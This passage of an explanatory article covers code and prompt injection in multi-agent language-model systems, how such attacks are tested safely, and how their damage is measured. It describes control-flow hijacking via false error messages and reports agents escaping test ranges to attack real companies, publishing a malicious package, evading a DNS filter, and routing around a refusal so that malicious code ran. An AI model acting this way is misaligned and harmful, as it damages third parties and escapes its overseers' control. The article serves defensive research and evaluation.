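# Injected Code in Multi-Agent Systems Built on Language Models: Attacks, Testing and Measured Damage

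## How a system of agents turns text into running code

A multi-agent system built on language models is a group of programs that divide a task among themselves, exchange text about it and often write and run software to finish it. By itself, the language model at its core can only predict the text likely to follow the text it receives. An agent is a language model working in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result comes back as text, which the model uses to choose the next action. An agent's tools are the functions it can call, such as a browser, a file reader or a shell (a program that accepts typed commands). Injected code is program code that an attacker places where such a system may store it, pass it on or run it.

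Two agents form a multi-agent system when their outputs affect one another through messages, shared state or delegated tasks. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of these systems, defines them by this interaction, regardless of the number of models. Two agents running on the same model still count as two, while a planner and a checker inside a single agent count as one.

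*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a general-purpose system of this sort from Microsoft Research. An orchestrator, the component that decides which agent acts next, directs four specialists: one browses the web, one opens files, one writes programs and one runs them. The specialist that runs programs contains no language model. It executes the Python code or shell commands that other components send it. Fourney and colleagues call it an agent, though it is closer to a tool. This kind of component, a code executor, turns text that an agent has written into a running program.

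Agents also need connections to outside data and services. Many get them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as a replacement for custom-built links to every data source. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the application that the person uses; it holds the conversation and enforces consent. A server is a program, on the same machine or a remote one, that offers tools, data or ready-made prompts. The host creates one client for each server to carry messages between them. By design, a server receives only the context it needs and cannot look into other servers. In practice, the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns, a client may share information freely with several servers at once, and many implementations omit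 authentication. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the specification acknowledges that MCP can open "arbitrary data access and code execution paths" and leaves consent and tool safety to whoever builds the hosts, clients and servers.

### Who acts next

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes three common arrangements of agents. In a round robin, the agents take turns in an order the developer sets in advance. In the second arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, knows about all the others and picks the next one at every step. A more elaborate design adds a task ledger, a written record outside the conversation that helps keep the orchestrator on task.

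Magentic-One uses the ledger design, with two nested loops. In the outer loop, the orchestrator fills the task ledger with the facts it has, the facts it must look up or work out, educated guesses, and a plan. In the inner loop, it answers five questions before each step and records the answers in a progress ledger: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get. A counter rises whenever the team loops or stalls. Once the counter passes a threshold, which Fourney and colleagues set at two, the orchestrator returns to the outer loop, revises the facts and the plan, and makes every agent clear its working context. The task ledger survives that reset, so a false "fact" recorded there can survive too. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a later system that gives the human user a larger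 role, keeps the orchestrator and the progress ledger.

Triedman and colleagues model a multi-agent system as a directed graph, MAS = (A, C), where A is the set of agents A₁ to Aₙ and C is the set of connections along which one agent can pass work to another. A run of the system is a trace, a sequence of actions in which the output of each action helps determine the next. The sequence of agents is known before the task begins if the order is fixed, but under an orchestrator it depends on text that arrives during the run, including text from outside. In control-flow hijacking, an attacker uses such text to change which agents the system calls and what it calls them to do. Once an agent has read a hostile document d′, the rest of the trace follows the attacker's sequence. A fixed order does not prevent malicious code from running, because the system calls the executor regardless of what the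 previous agent wrote. Triedman and colleagues got malicious code to run under all three arrangements.

### A harmless request, step by step

Suppose a user attaches a file of last year's sales and asks for a summary. The system is modelled on Magentic-One, without its browser, and has four components: an orchestrator, a file reader, a coder and an executor.

The orchestrator reads the request and makes a plan. It trusts the user, as it should, and it also trusts the short descriptions of what each agent can do. It then sends the file reader to open the attachment, and the reader returns the text. The orchestrator correctly treats this report as a true account of the file. But although the report arrives under the reader's name, most of its words come from whoever wrote the file, a person the system has never identified.

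The summary needs monthly totals, so the orchestrator gives the coder an instruction and an excerpt. The coder relies on the orchestrator for the purpose of the job and on the excerpt for the layout of the columns, and it has no other source for either. It writes a short program, which the executor runs with whatever permissions the developer has granted. The executor cannot determine what the code is for, so it relies on every component upstream.

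The first run fails because one column holds words where the program expects numbers. The executor returns an error message, the orchestrator forwards it to the coder, and the coder repairs the program. The second run produces the totals. The orchestrator writes the summary, and the user trusts the result without having seen any of the intermediate messages.

The exchange carried two kinds of information. The sales figures are data, which determine the content of the answer, so wrong figures would have given the user a wrong total. The error message is a status report, which determines what the system does next, so a false one could have sent the orchestrator to a different agent with a different job. Triedman and colleagues class such reports as metadata, along with progress updates and other operational messages. Both kinds travel as ordinary text, often inside the same message, and an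 orchestrator that ignored error messages could not have finished even this small task. The NSA's list of risks in MCP systems includes one agent assuming that another's output is valid without explicitly verifying it.

### Injected code and injected instructions

Confusion between data and instructions is much older than language models. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, trace one root of software vulnerabilities to the basic design of digital computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. The standard example is SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. A website builds a database query by pasting a visitor's input into a command. If the input contains query-language syntax, the database executes part of the input. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by sending the command and the input separately,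 so the database can never interpret the input as a command.

Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gave the example of a candidate who hides a line asking for approval in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. He argued that the comparison with SQL injection is misleading because databases separate commands from data, and parameterised queries can enforce that separation. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from a sequence of tokens. Developers can train it to give priority to their instructions or mark outside text as data, but the underlying technology does not separate the two. He therefore doubted that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way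 parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

In a system of agents, prompt injection can lead to injected code, because agents can write or run code in response to plain-language instructions. The two are still different problems, and both differ from two other events with similar symptoms.

| Event | Who causes it | What enters the system | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected code | An attacker | A program, or part of one, in a file, tool or message | A component runs code from a source that nobody approved |
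| Prompt injection | An attacker | Text in material that a model reads | The model treats the material as an instruction |
| Jailbreak | The user | A direct request that aims to defeat the model's safeguards | The model complies where it should refuse |
| Honest bug | No attacker | A faulty program from a developer or an agent | The program does something its author did not intend |

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a code or prompt injection, for example someone who only asked for a summary. Agents also write faulty programs and misread files when no one is attacking them, so a crash or a deleted file during an attack is weak evidence that the attack caused it unless it is compared with runs of the same task without the attack.

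A file that contains both a piece of code and a request to run it attempts both code injection and prompt injection, and the two can have different outcomes. If the file reader copies both parts into its report and the system still writes the summary, the code has entered the system but had no effect. If an agent obeys the request but the coder writes a new program to satisfy it, the prompt injection has succeeded but the injected code has not run. Both attacks have succeeded only if the executor runs the code from the file.

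The request may also be written as a status report, such as a notice that the file will not open in the normal way. Triedman and colleagues class this attack separately because it acts on the coordination between agents, and they reserve "indirect prompt injection" for planted instructions that act on one agent's reasoning. Under the broader definition used above, it is also a prompt injection. Their distinction is useful for testing, because a test that examines agents one at a time could pass all of them and miss an attack that takes effect only when the orchestrator acts on a report.

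### Three ways in

The content that agents read is the most exposed route of attack. Web pages, emails, shared documents, images and audio recordings can carry hostile material. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with its user, because an ordinary task can lead an agent to the material. Yang and colleagues call such an attacker an external adversary, and they include anyone who controls an outside service that the system uses.

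The second route is the outside tools and plug-ins that agents load. A tool is already software, so a malicious one can do damage when it starts or when an agent calls it, without first manipulating any model. The NSA describes orchestrators that look up tool names automatically in public registries, which allowed attackers to get their own code loaded under a name that collided with a legitimate one. Tools also come with descriptions, which a model reads to choose between them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber security agencies, observes that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Approval at installation gives limited protection, because an MCP server can often change what it does afterwards without triggering a new request for consent.

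An attacker may also alter programs or messages inside the system. After the coder finishes a program and before the executor runs it, the program sits in a message or a file, and anyone who can change that message or file controls what runs. The six agencies warn that attackers could alter, replay or forge messages between components. Yang and colleagues distinguish control of one participating agent from control of shared infrastructure, such as the orchestrator, the message router or the store of common memory. Control of shared infrastructure gives an attacker influence over more of the system. Stored plans and summaries can also carry an attacker's influence into later work after the original source is gone.

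One attack can use several of these routes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners constructed a scenario in which an overloaded system selects a malicious tool, the tool's output carries harmful instructions back into the system, and those instructions compromise a second agent that trusts the first.

### The confused deputy

In all of these cases, the attacker lacks the authority to run code on the user's machine, but some component of the system has it. Computer security researchers have called this the confused deputy problem since the 1980s. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also let the compiler write files in the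 compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. The fault appeared when the company added the new permission, because the compiler then acted with authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and had no way to keep them separate. The compiler was a confused deputy, a trusted component that an outsider induces to use its authority on the outsider's behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have specified that file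 to the compiler.

An orchestrator is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the user's authority to call the executor, and it takes in text from people who have no authority. When a file reader passes hostile text upward, the orchestrator receives it as the output of a trusted agent, with no sign of where it originated. David C argues that this is worse than Hardy's case, because developers can repair a classical confused deputy, while a language model is "inherently confusable". Nothing inside the model separates the user's request from a stranger's. Developers can still apply Hardy's solution outside the model, in ordinary software that limits what an agent may do after it has read untrusted material, and David C recommends that they put most of their effort there.

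Long chains of delegation make violations harder to notice. Yang and colleagues describe sequences in which the system may accept the input, the intermediate task looks reasonable and the final action is valid for the agent that requested it. Only someone who traces the request's origin through the whole sequence can see the violation. The six agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to email, contracts and payments and that other agents rely on. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow gains the agent's privileges, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every recorded action.

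This also explains how agents that each refuse harmful acts can together perform one. An agent that handles only a fragment of a task may not recognise that the task is harmful. If an agent does refuse, the orchestrator receives the refusal as another status report and, because its job is to get round obstacles, can rephrase the request or give it to another agent. The executor has no language model, so it cannot refuse anything. Triedman and colleagues recorded a run in AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building such systems, in which the coder declined to write malicious code, the file-reading agent then wrote some with a comment warning against running it, and the executor ran it.

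A failure in a multi-agent system does not necessarily come from combining the agents, since a single agent with the same tools might have failed in the same way. Yang and colleagues propose testing most such cases by removing the connection between the agents and seeing whether the harm persists, shrinks or disappears. If it persists unchanged, the system inherited the weakness from one of its parts.

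### Disclosure, corruption and loss of availability

Security engineers sort the consequences of running hostile code into three kinds. One is disclosure, in which someone learns what they should not. In the sales example, the program could send the file, or a password stored beside it, to an outside address. Running the executor in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code can reach, reduces this danger but does not remove it. The system needs the user's data to work, and Triedman and colleagues point out that any data the user keeps in the sandbox remains exposed.

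Corruption means an unauthorised change to data, programs or results. The code might alter the sales file, or leave it alone and change only the totals, so that the user receives a fluent summary with false figures. The task can still look complete, and an evaluation that checks only whether the system produced an answer would count the task as a success. An attack success rate is the share of eligible trials in which a stated attack outcome occurred, so it depends heavily on which outcome the experimenters chose to count.

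Loss of availability means that the user cannot get the work done at a tolerable speed or cost, or at all. An attack that aims for this is called a denial of service. It may not need to run any injected code, since text alone can make a system that plans, retries and delegates use up its resources. The NSA warns of recursive task requests and of legitimate but excessively complex tasks that exhaust a server's resources, and adds that operators can find these hard to distinguish from ordinary heavy use. Magentic-One's stall counter partly limits fruitless repetition, but each time the counter runs out, the orchestrator makes a new plan and starts again, until it reaches whatever cap on time or attempts the developer has set.

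## How attacks are tested without causing harm

To learn how often an attack works, researchers have to let a real system of agents read hostile material and act on it. They keep the agents, models and orchestration real but replace everything the agents could damage. For the sales summary described earlier, the file would contain invented figures, the mail server would accept messages without delivering them, and any passwords stored with the file would be fake. If each run uses its own fake passwords, researchers can also identify which run leaked a password that appears elsewhere.

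The network is harder to replace, because most agents depend on a language model that runs on someone else's servers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models' hacking skills. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and can connect only to the model's programming interface. The access keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox, where code running inside cannot steal them. Testers check this configuration before every evaluation. They also have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Finally, they confirm that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it.

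Anthropic also wants every prompt to state what is in scope, phrased as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim about the environment. Tests of injected code can only partly follow this advice, because if the prompt warns the agents about hostile files, the test no longer measures what happens to an ordinary user who gives no warning. Testers who leave out the warning have to rely more on barriers outside the model to prevent harm.

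Limits on time, memory and spending stop a run that gets stuck, and a reset returns the system to a known state before the next one. The reset also has to clear the agents' stored memories and summaries. Test cases also need separate files. When Triedman and colleagues asked an AutoGen system to describe a harmless file in a directory that also held several attack files, the system finished the task, then explored the directory, found one of the attack files and executed it. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, can give each test case its own files, according to its documentation.

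### Inert payloads

The safest way to test whether a system would run hostile code is to stop the code just before it runs. Triedman and colleagues changed the code executor so that, instead of running the payload, it wrote a string unique to that experiment to a file and exited. The payload was a short, undisguised program that would have given a remote server control of the machine. They left its text intact so the agents could still recognise it as dangerous and refuse to run it.

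The marker could miss an attack if the code reached the executor in an unexpected form. As a backup, the researchers directed the payload to their own server, which only listened for connections and printed them. They also searched the full logs for attacks that had run without leaving the marker, and checked by hand. They tried having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classify the logs, but it missed too many cases. The listener ran on a cloud service, so the machines under test needed a connection to the outside, which a listener inside the test network would have avoided.

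The researchers ran each variant of the attack ten times. With three versions of the false error message and two wordings of the user's request, this gave 60 runs for each combination of framework, orchestrator, model and type of input. For comparison, they asked the same systems to open harmless files and web pages with identically phrased requests. Depending on the model, the systems opened 96% to 100% of the local files and 86% to 100% of the web pages. Some attacks may therefore have failed only because an agent could not open the page.

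Microsoft used the Windows calculator as a harmless payload to demonstrate a flaw in AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface for AutoGen, that let a web page start programs on a developer's computer. Its researchers ran the whole test on a single workstation, where they built a small agent that summarises web pages and had it load a hostile page. Within seconds, AutoGen Studio opened the calculator on the desktop, under the developer's own account.

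The calculator demonstration proves that a stranger's page could choose a program and have the machine start it with the developer's permissions. An attacker who can do that can also start a harmful program. But the demonstration gives no success rate, and it leaves open whether security software would have stopped a recognisably malicious program or whether stolen data could have left the network. The Cornell marker does support a success rate, because the researchers counted it over many runs. However, the executor exits at the marker, so the agents cannot notice the damage, recover or finish the user's task, and a test of this design cannot measure task success after the code has run.

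A harmless payload can also make an attack look more successful than it would be with a harmful one. A model may agree to open a calculator even if it would refuse to run a program that seizes control of a machine. Triedman and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the malicious code unchanged and making the executor harmless. The problem hardly arose in Microsoft's demonstration, because the page's script delivered the command without needing a model's approval.

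### Containers, intercepted kernels and virtual machines

If the substitute fails and live code runs, the damage depends on the sandbox. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they expose of the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. The kernel controls memory, files and network connections, and programs request access to them through system calls.

A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but runs it on the host's kernel. Containers on one machine therefore share the kernel's network code, file caches and memory management. According to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, a post on the developer blog shayon.dev, a flaw in how the kernel reads a malformed network packet affects every container on that host.

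Google's gVisor, the best-known kernel-intercepting sandbox, handles much of the Linux system-call interface in ordinary software outside the kernel. IT Brief UK describes it as an extra layer between the untrusted code and the host. Hostile code has to defeat gVisor before it can attack the kernel.

A virtual machine isolates the code further by giving it a complete simulated computer with its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. Virtual machines usually use more memory and take longer to start, and the delays add up when a study needs thousands of clean resets.

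UK AISI matches the level of isolation to the risk of the test. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, Inspect has two built-in options, Docker containers and a "local" mode. Local mode provides no separation from the machine running the evaluation, so it should be used only when that machine is already inside another sandbox. UK AISI's sandboxing toolkit adds virtual machines for high-risk evaluations and Kubernetes, which manages large groups of containers, for more complex environments. UK AISI also has a written protocol for choosing between these options.

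UK AISI has since built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of containers. Each container sits inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent can escape the container without reaching real systems. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* lists 18 scenarios, which cover the container software, the tools that manage it and the kernel. Some scenarios include known mistakes, such as a container with excessive privileges, so success on them is weaker evidence that an agent could escape a carefully configured container.

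Virtual machines don't guarantee containment either. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported the results of having the company's strongest models attack its own containment, which included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Few studies of injected code involve agents that are as capable and try as hard to escape, but a sandbox that could contain the models of 2024 may not contain current ones.

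### Tests that aim to exhaust a system

Researchers can demonstrate code execution harmlessly by opening a calculator. Denial of service has no full equivalent, because measuring a slowdown requires causing one. A chapter on sandboxing published by AI Engineer lists shared capacity among the assets a sandbox should protect, alongside host files, credentials, other users and internal services. Processor and memory limits on each sandbox give some protection. A dedicated machine gives more, and it also keeps the test from distorting the timings of other experiments.

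The permitted connection to the model also needs a limit, because even in a test, agents caught in a loop send requests to a commercial service that charges for them. Researchers can cap the number of requests and the total cost, or host a model themselves, though a different model may loop less readily than the one they meant to study.

Every cap also affects the result. If researchers stop a run after ten minutes, they know only that the task needed at least ten minutes. An average that treats ten minutes as the finishing time understates the damage, so a study should report the cap and how many runs reached it. Monitoring can also distort the figures, so a fair comparison needs the same monitors in the runs without an attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of the company's monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power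 being monitored. The mechanism that stops a run has to work from outside the overloaded system, because a stop command that waits in the same queue as the flood of requests may arrive too late.

### When the test range leaks

In 2026, several organisations discovered that their test ranges, the networks in which they let models practise hacking, were not closed as intended. The testers had told the agents to attack a target, and the agents reached real systems. These were containment failures rather than cases of injected code, because no outsider had planted anything for the agents to read.

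On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated test environment and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. The prompts stated that Claude, Anthropic's model, had no internet access. It did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company noticed for months.

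One fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four separate runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and broke in. In another exercise, Claude, acting as the attacker, published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed and ran it within about an hour. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had attacked a real website from a misconfigured Irregular range, again because a fictional target's name matched a real domain. Microsoft gave the hostile page in its AutoGen Studio demonstration an address ending in ".example", which nobody can register.

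In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised that view in September, after a previously missed set of transcripts revealed a fourth incident. It concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Both judgements imply that test designers cannot contain an agent by telling it that its surroundings are simulated.

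UK AISI had a different failure, since it had deliberately left the internet open so that agents could fetch their own tools, as a human attacker would. The prompt named the networks they could attack but did not explain how they could use the rest of the internet. UK AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the evaluation had started three days earlier, according to OpenAI. CyberScoop reported that the institute stressed that no model had escaped a sandbox. A stronger virtual machine would not have helped, because the agents used internet access they had been given.

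A stop mechanism can also fail. On September 20, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filter on domain-name lookups, which turn website names into network addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

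OpenAI's later rules address both weaknesses. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company now also monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, after concluding from the Hugging Face incident that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. Most academic groups cannot afford systems on this scale, but they can use an inert payload, which limits the harm if the code escapes their test range.

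### What researchers disclose, and when

Security researchers who find a flaw normally report it to the software's maintainers and publish after the repair. Microsoft's team did this with AutoGen Studio. The maintainers fixed the development version before any packaged release included the affected feature, so the flaw exposed only developers who had built the program from its source code during a limited period. The researchers confirmed this by downloading the current release and searching all 55 of its Python files for the vulnerable component. They then published the technical details, with a notice that the attack no longer worked on current builds.

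This order suits flaws that a patch can fix, but no single patch can fix the Cornell attack because it exploits orchestrators' normal response to error reports. Triedman and colleagues listed their false error messages and request wordings in an appendix, which lets others repeat the experiment but also reuse the attack. For SandboxEscapeBench, UK AISI released scenarios based on known classes of vulnerability but kept a private set for its own evaluations, citing security and the integrity of the tests. A public test can end up in the training data of the models it is supposed to measure.

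After an accident, the affected organisations should also be told first. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24, contacted the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by the time of publication had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic released the transcript of the PyPI incident and withheld the others to protect the organisations involved, but it gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to the transcripts so that METR could conduct its own review.

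## How damage to task success and reliability is measured

The marker from an inert payload records only that the attacker's code ran. To find out whether the user still received a correct summary, how long it took and what it cost, researchers run the same tasks with and without the attack and compare the results.

This section uses an invented example throughout. A team has 200 tasks like the sales summary and runs each one twice, once with a harmless file and once with a hostile file. The payload leaves a marker and then lets the run continue, so the team can also check the finished work. With the attack, the average cost of a run rises from $0.20 to $0.50, the number of tasks completed correctly falls from 180 to 120, and the marker appears in 30 runs.

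### Attack success rate

An attack success rate is a fraction:

attack success rate = eligible trials in which the stated outcome occurred ÷ all eligible trials

In the example, a trial is one attacked run and the outcome is the appearance of the marker, so the rate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. Another team could report a much smaller figure from the same runs by counting agents or messages instead. Suppose four agents exchange a total of 20 messages in each run, and in each of the 30 compromised runs a single message from a single agent set off the code. The rate per agent is 30 ÷ 800, or 3.75%, and the rate per message is 30 ÷ 4,000, or 0.75%. A user who delegates whole tasks needs the rate per run, while the rate per message is more useful to someone designing a filter that checks messages one at a time.

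The rate also depends on how far an attack must get before it counts. The team's logs might show this:

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of all 200 runs | Share of runs at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent read the hostile text | 190 | 95% | 95% |
| An agent relayed it to another agent | 100 | 50% | 53% |
| An agent asked the executor to run the code | 40 | 20% | 40% |
| The code ran | 30 | 15% | 75% |
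| The code did harm | Not measured | – | – |

In ten runs, no agent read the file. If the team excludes those runs, the attack success rate rises to 30 ÷ 190, or 16%. The last row is empty because an inert payload does no harm, so the team can only infer the potential harm from what the code could have reached.

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, tracked stages of this kind across 950 runs by placing a unique string in each hostile text and searching every tool call for it. In one test, an agent read a hostile web page and saved a summary to shared memory, and a second agent used the summary to send a report. The hostile text reached the first agent every time. With two Claude models, the string never entered the summary in 40 runs. With GPT-4o-mini, it reached an outgoing message in all eight runs. A final attack success rate of 0% for Claude would not have shown that the attack failed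 at the summary, before the second agent could refuse it. Wang calls the last stage "executed", but a run reaches it when the string appears in an outgoing tool call, even if no injected program runs.

*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the spread of an attack with a single number, the Propagation Vulnerability Index. The index averages the attack success rates from compromising each agent in turn, with more weight given to agents further from the final answer. If an attack succeeds 40% of the time from an agent one step away and 20% of the time from an agent three steps away, the index is (1 × 40% + 3 × 20%) ÷ 4, or 25%.

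Averages over several kinds of attack need care because they depend on how each kind is weighted. Wang's overall success rate for attacks on the model DeepSeek Chat is 25%, from 17 successes in 68 runs. The attack failed in all 24 runs in which the hostile text was already in stored memory. It succeeded in all 16 runs in which the text came from a tool or another agent relayed it from a web page. Attempts to make the agent raise its own privileges succeeded in one of 28 runs. Giving the four kinds of attack equal weight would raise the overall rate to 51%.

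An attacker who can retry has a higher chance of success than the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At 15% per attempt, ten attempts give an 80% chance. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a published comparison of two jailbreaks that mixed single-attempt and repeated-attempt success rates. One method got 392 sampled responses per prompt, from which a program picked the most promising, and scored 89%. The other got one response and scored 31%. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the figures cannot show which method was better.

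Mistakes in deciding which attacks succeeded can also distort a comparison. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it gives one system 46% and the other 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. A marker that only the running payload can write avoids most false positives, although it can still miss attacks.

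Studies differ on whether a failed task counts for or against the attacker. In *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, a direct prompt injection succeeds if an agent calls the tool named in the injected instruction. When the attack consists of agents that deliberately contradict each other, an unfinished task can also count as a success. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, study an attack that inflates running costs and count it as successful only if the final answer is correct. An attack that made every task fail could therefore score 100% if unfinished tasks count as successes and 0% if a correct answer is required.

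In an audit published in September 2026, Yang and colleagues examined 44 works whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Thirteen compute an attack success rate (ASR), but they differ in what they count and in which trials are eligible. A rate of 60% may describe different events in different works, so readers cannot rank or average the figures unless the definitions match. Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers name the unit (as in "per-run ASR"), define the event and report task success separately.

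### Task success, time and cost

Clean task success is the share of legitimate tasks that a system completes correctly without an attack, and task success under attack is the same share during an attack. An and colleagues call these measures benign utility and utility under attack. In the invented example, they are 90% and 60%.

The damage is then 30 percentage points, or a third of the original success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents cope with accidental faults, such as tools that time out, by dividing accuracy with the faults by accuracy without them and capping the result at 1. The paper did not study attacks, but the same ratio would be 0.67 here. It would also be 0.67 for a system that fell from 9% to 6%, so a study should report both underlying rates.

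The tasks should be the same with and without the attack. Kavathekar and colleagues measure ordinary performance on 100 harmless tasks that are separate from their 300 attack cases. The harmless tasks show whether a system is useful, but a difference in performance between the two sets could come from the difficulty of the tasks as well as from the attack. They also combine safety and task performance in one Effective Robustness Score, so two systems can get the same score for different reasons. For example, one may be safe but often fail at its tasks.

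Completion within a deadline is the share of all runs that finish correctly by a set time. It counts late answers as failures because a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. Slowdown is the time a task takes under attack divided by the time it takes without one. Calculating slowdown only from completed runs can be misleading, because an attack that makes the longest tasks fail leaves only the quicker ones to measure. Researchers can avoid this by treating failed runs as never finishing and comparing medians, provided that more than half of the runs succeed.

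An attack may also slow other users' work. Zhou and colleagues measured this by recording how fast a harmless workload progressed on the same machines as the attacked system.

Cost per completed task is total spending on all runs, including failures, divided by the number of tasks completed correctly. In the example, it rises from $0.22 ($40 ÷ 180) to $0.83 ($100 ÷ 120). This 3.75-fold increase is the product of a 2.5-fold increase from more expensive runs and a 1.5-fold increase from the lower success rate. Real attacks can have a larger effect on individual tasks. *SkillBloat* (2026) reports that a malicious add-on for a coding agent raised the cost of one very simple task from $0.21 to $5.41.

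### Repeated success and recovery

Many jobs require a system to succeed several times in a row. If each task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of five straight successes is p⁵. The attack in the example reduces this chance from 59% to 8%.

| Measure (invented example) | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the marker appears | – | 15% |
| Task success | 90% | 60% |
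| Average cost per run | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Cost per completed task | $0.22 | $0.83 |
| Chance of five successes in a row | 59% | 8% |

The formula fits five different tasks drawn at random, but it can be badly wrong for one task run five times. Suppose the attacked system always succeeds at 60% of the tasks and always fails at the rest. If the team picks a task at random and runs it five times, the chance of five successes is 60%. The independence assumption can also fail when a shared cause, such as an overloaded server, affects several runs at once.

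Researchers can tell these cases apart only by repeating each task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists reasons why attempts at the same task differ, including random sampling by the model, ambiguous instructions and tool errors, and notes that most benchmarks do not quantify them. Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on one task. The score is 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if each task succeeds half the time. An attack that makes every attempt fail also produces a score of 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

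Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. They set the models' adjustable randomness to zero where they could, but agents still often failed to repeat a success. Because results vary even without an attack, researchers who repeat only the attacked runs could mistake this variation for an effect of the attack. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which all k attempts must succeed, leave stored data correct and cause no side effects.

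Recovery time measures how long a system takes to return to correct work after a fault. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) divides it into the time needed to detect the fault, choose a response and carry it out. The paper reports the median alongside the mean, because a few slow recoveries, such as those that wait for human approval, can dominate the mean. Its formal definition, however, measures from the moment the system detects the fault. For an attack, measuring from when the harm begins makes more sense, because an intrusion can go unnoticed for much longer than it takes to repair.

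Some systems never recover. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes tasks that ran to completion with steps silently missing after several tools had failed, and treats their recovery time as effectively infinite. Averaging only the runs that recovered leaves out these worst cases, so researchers also need to report the share of runs that recovered within a set time.

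### How many runs are enough

If an attack fails ten times out of ten, it may still work fairly often. When the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, known as a one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

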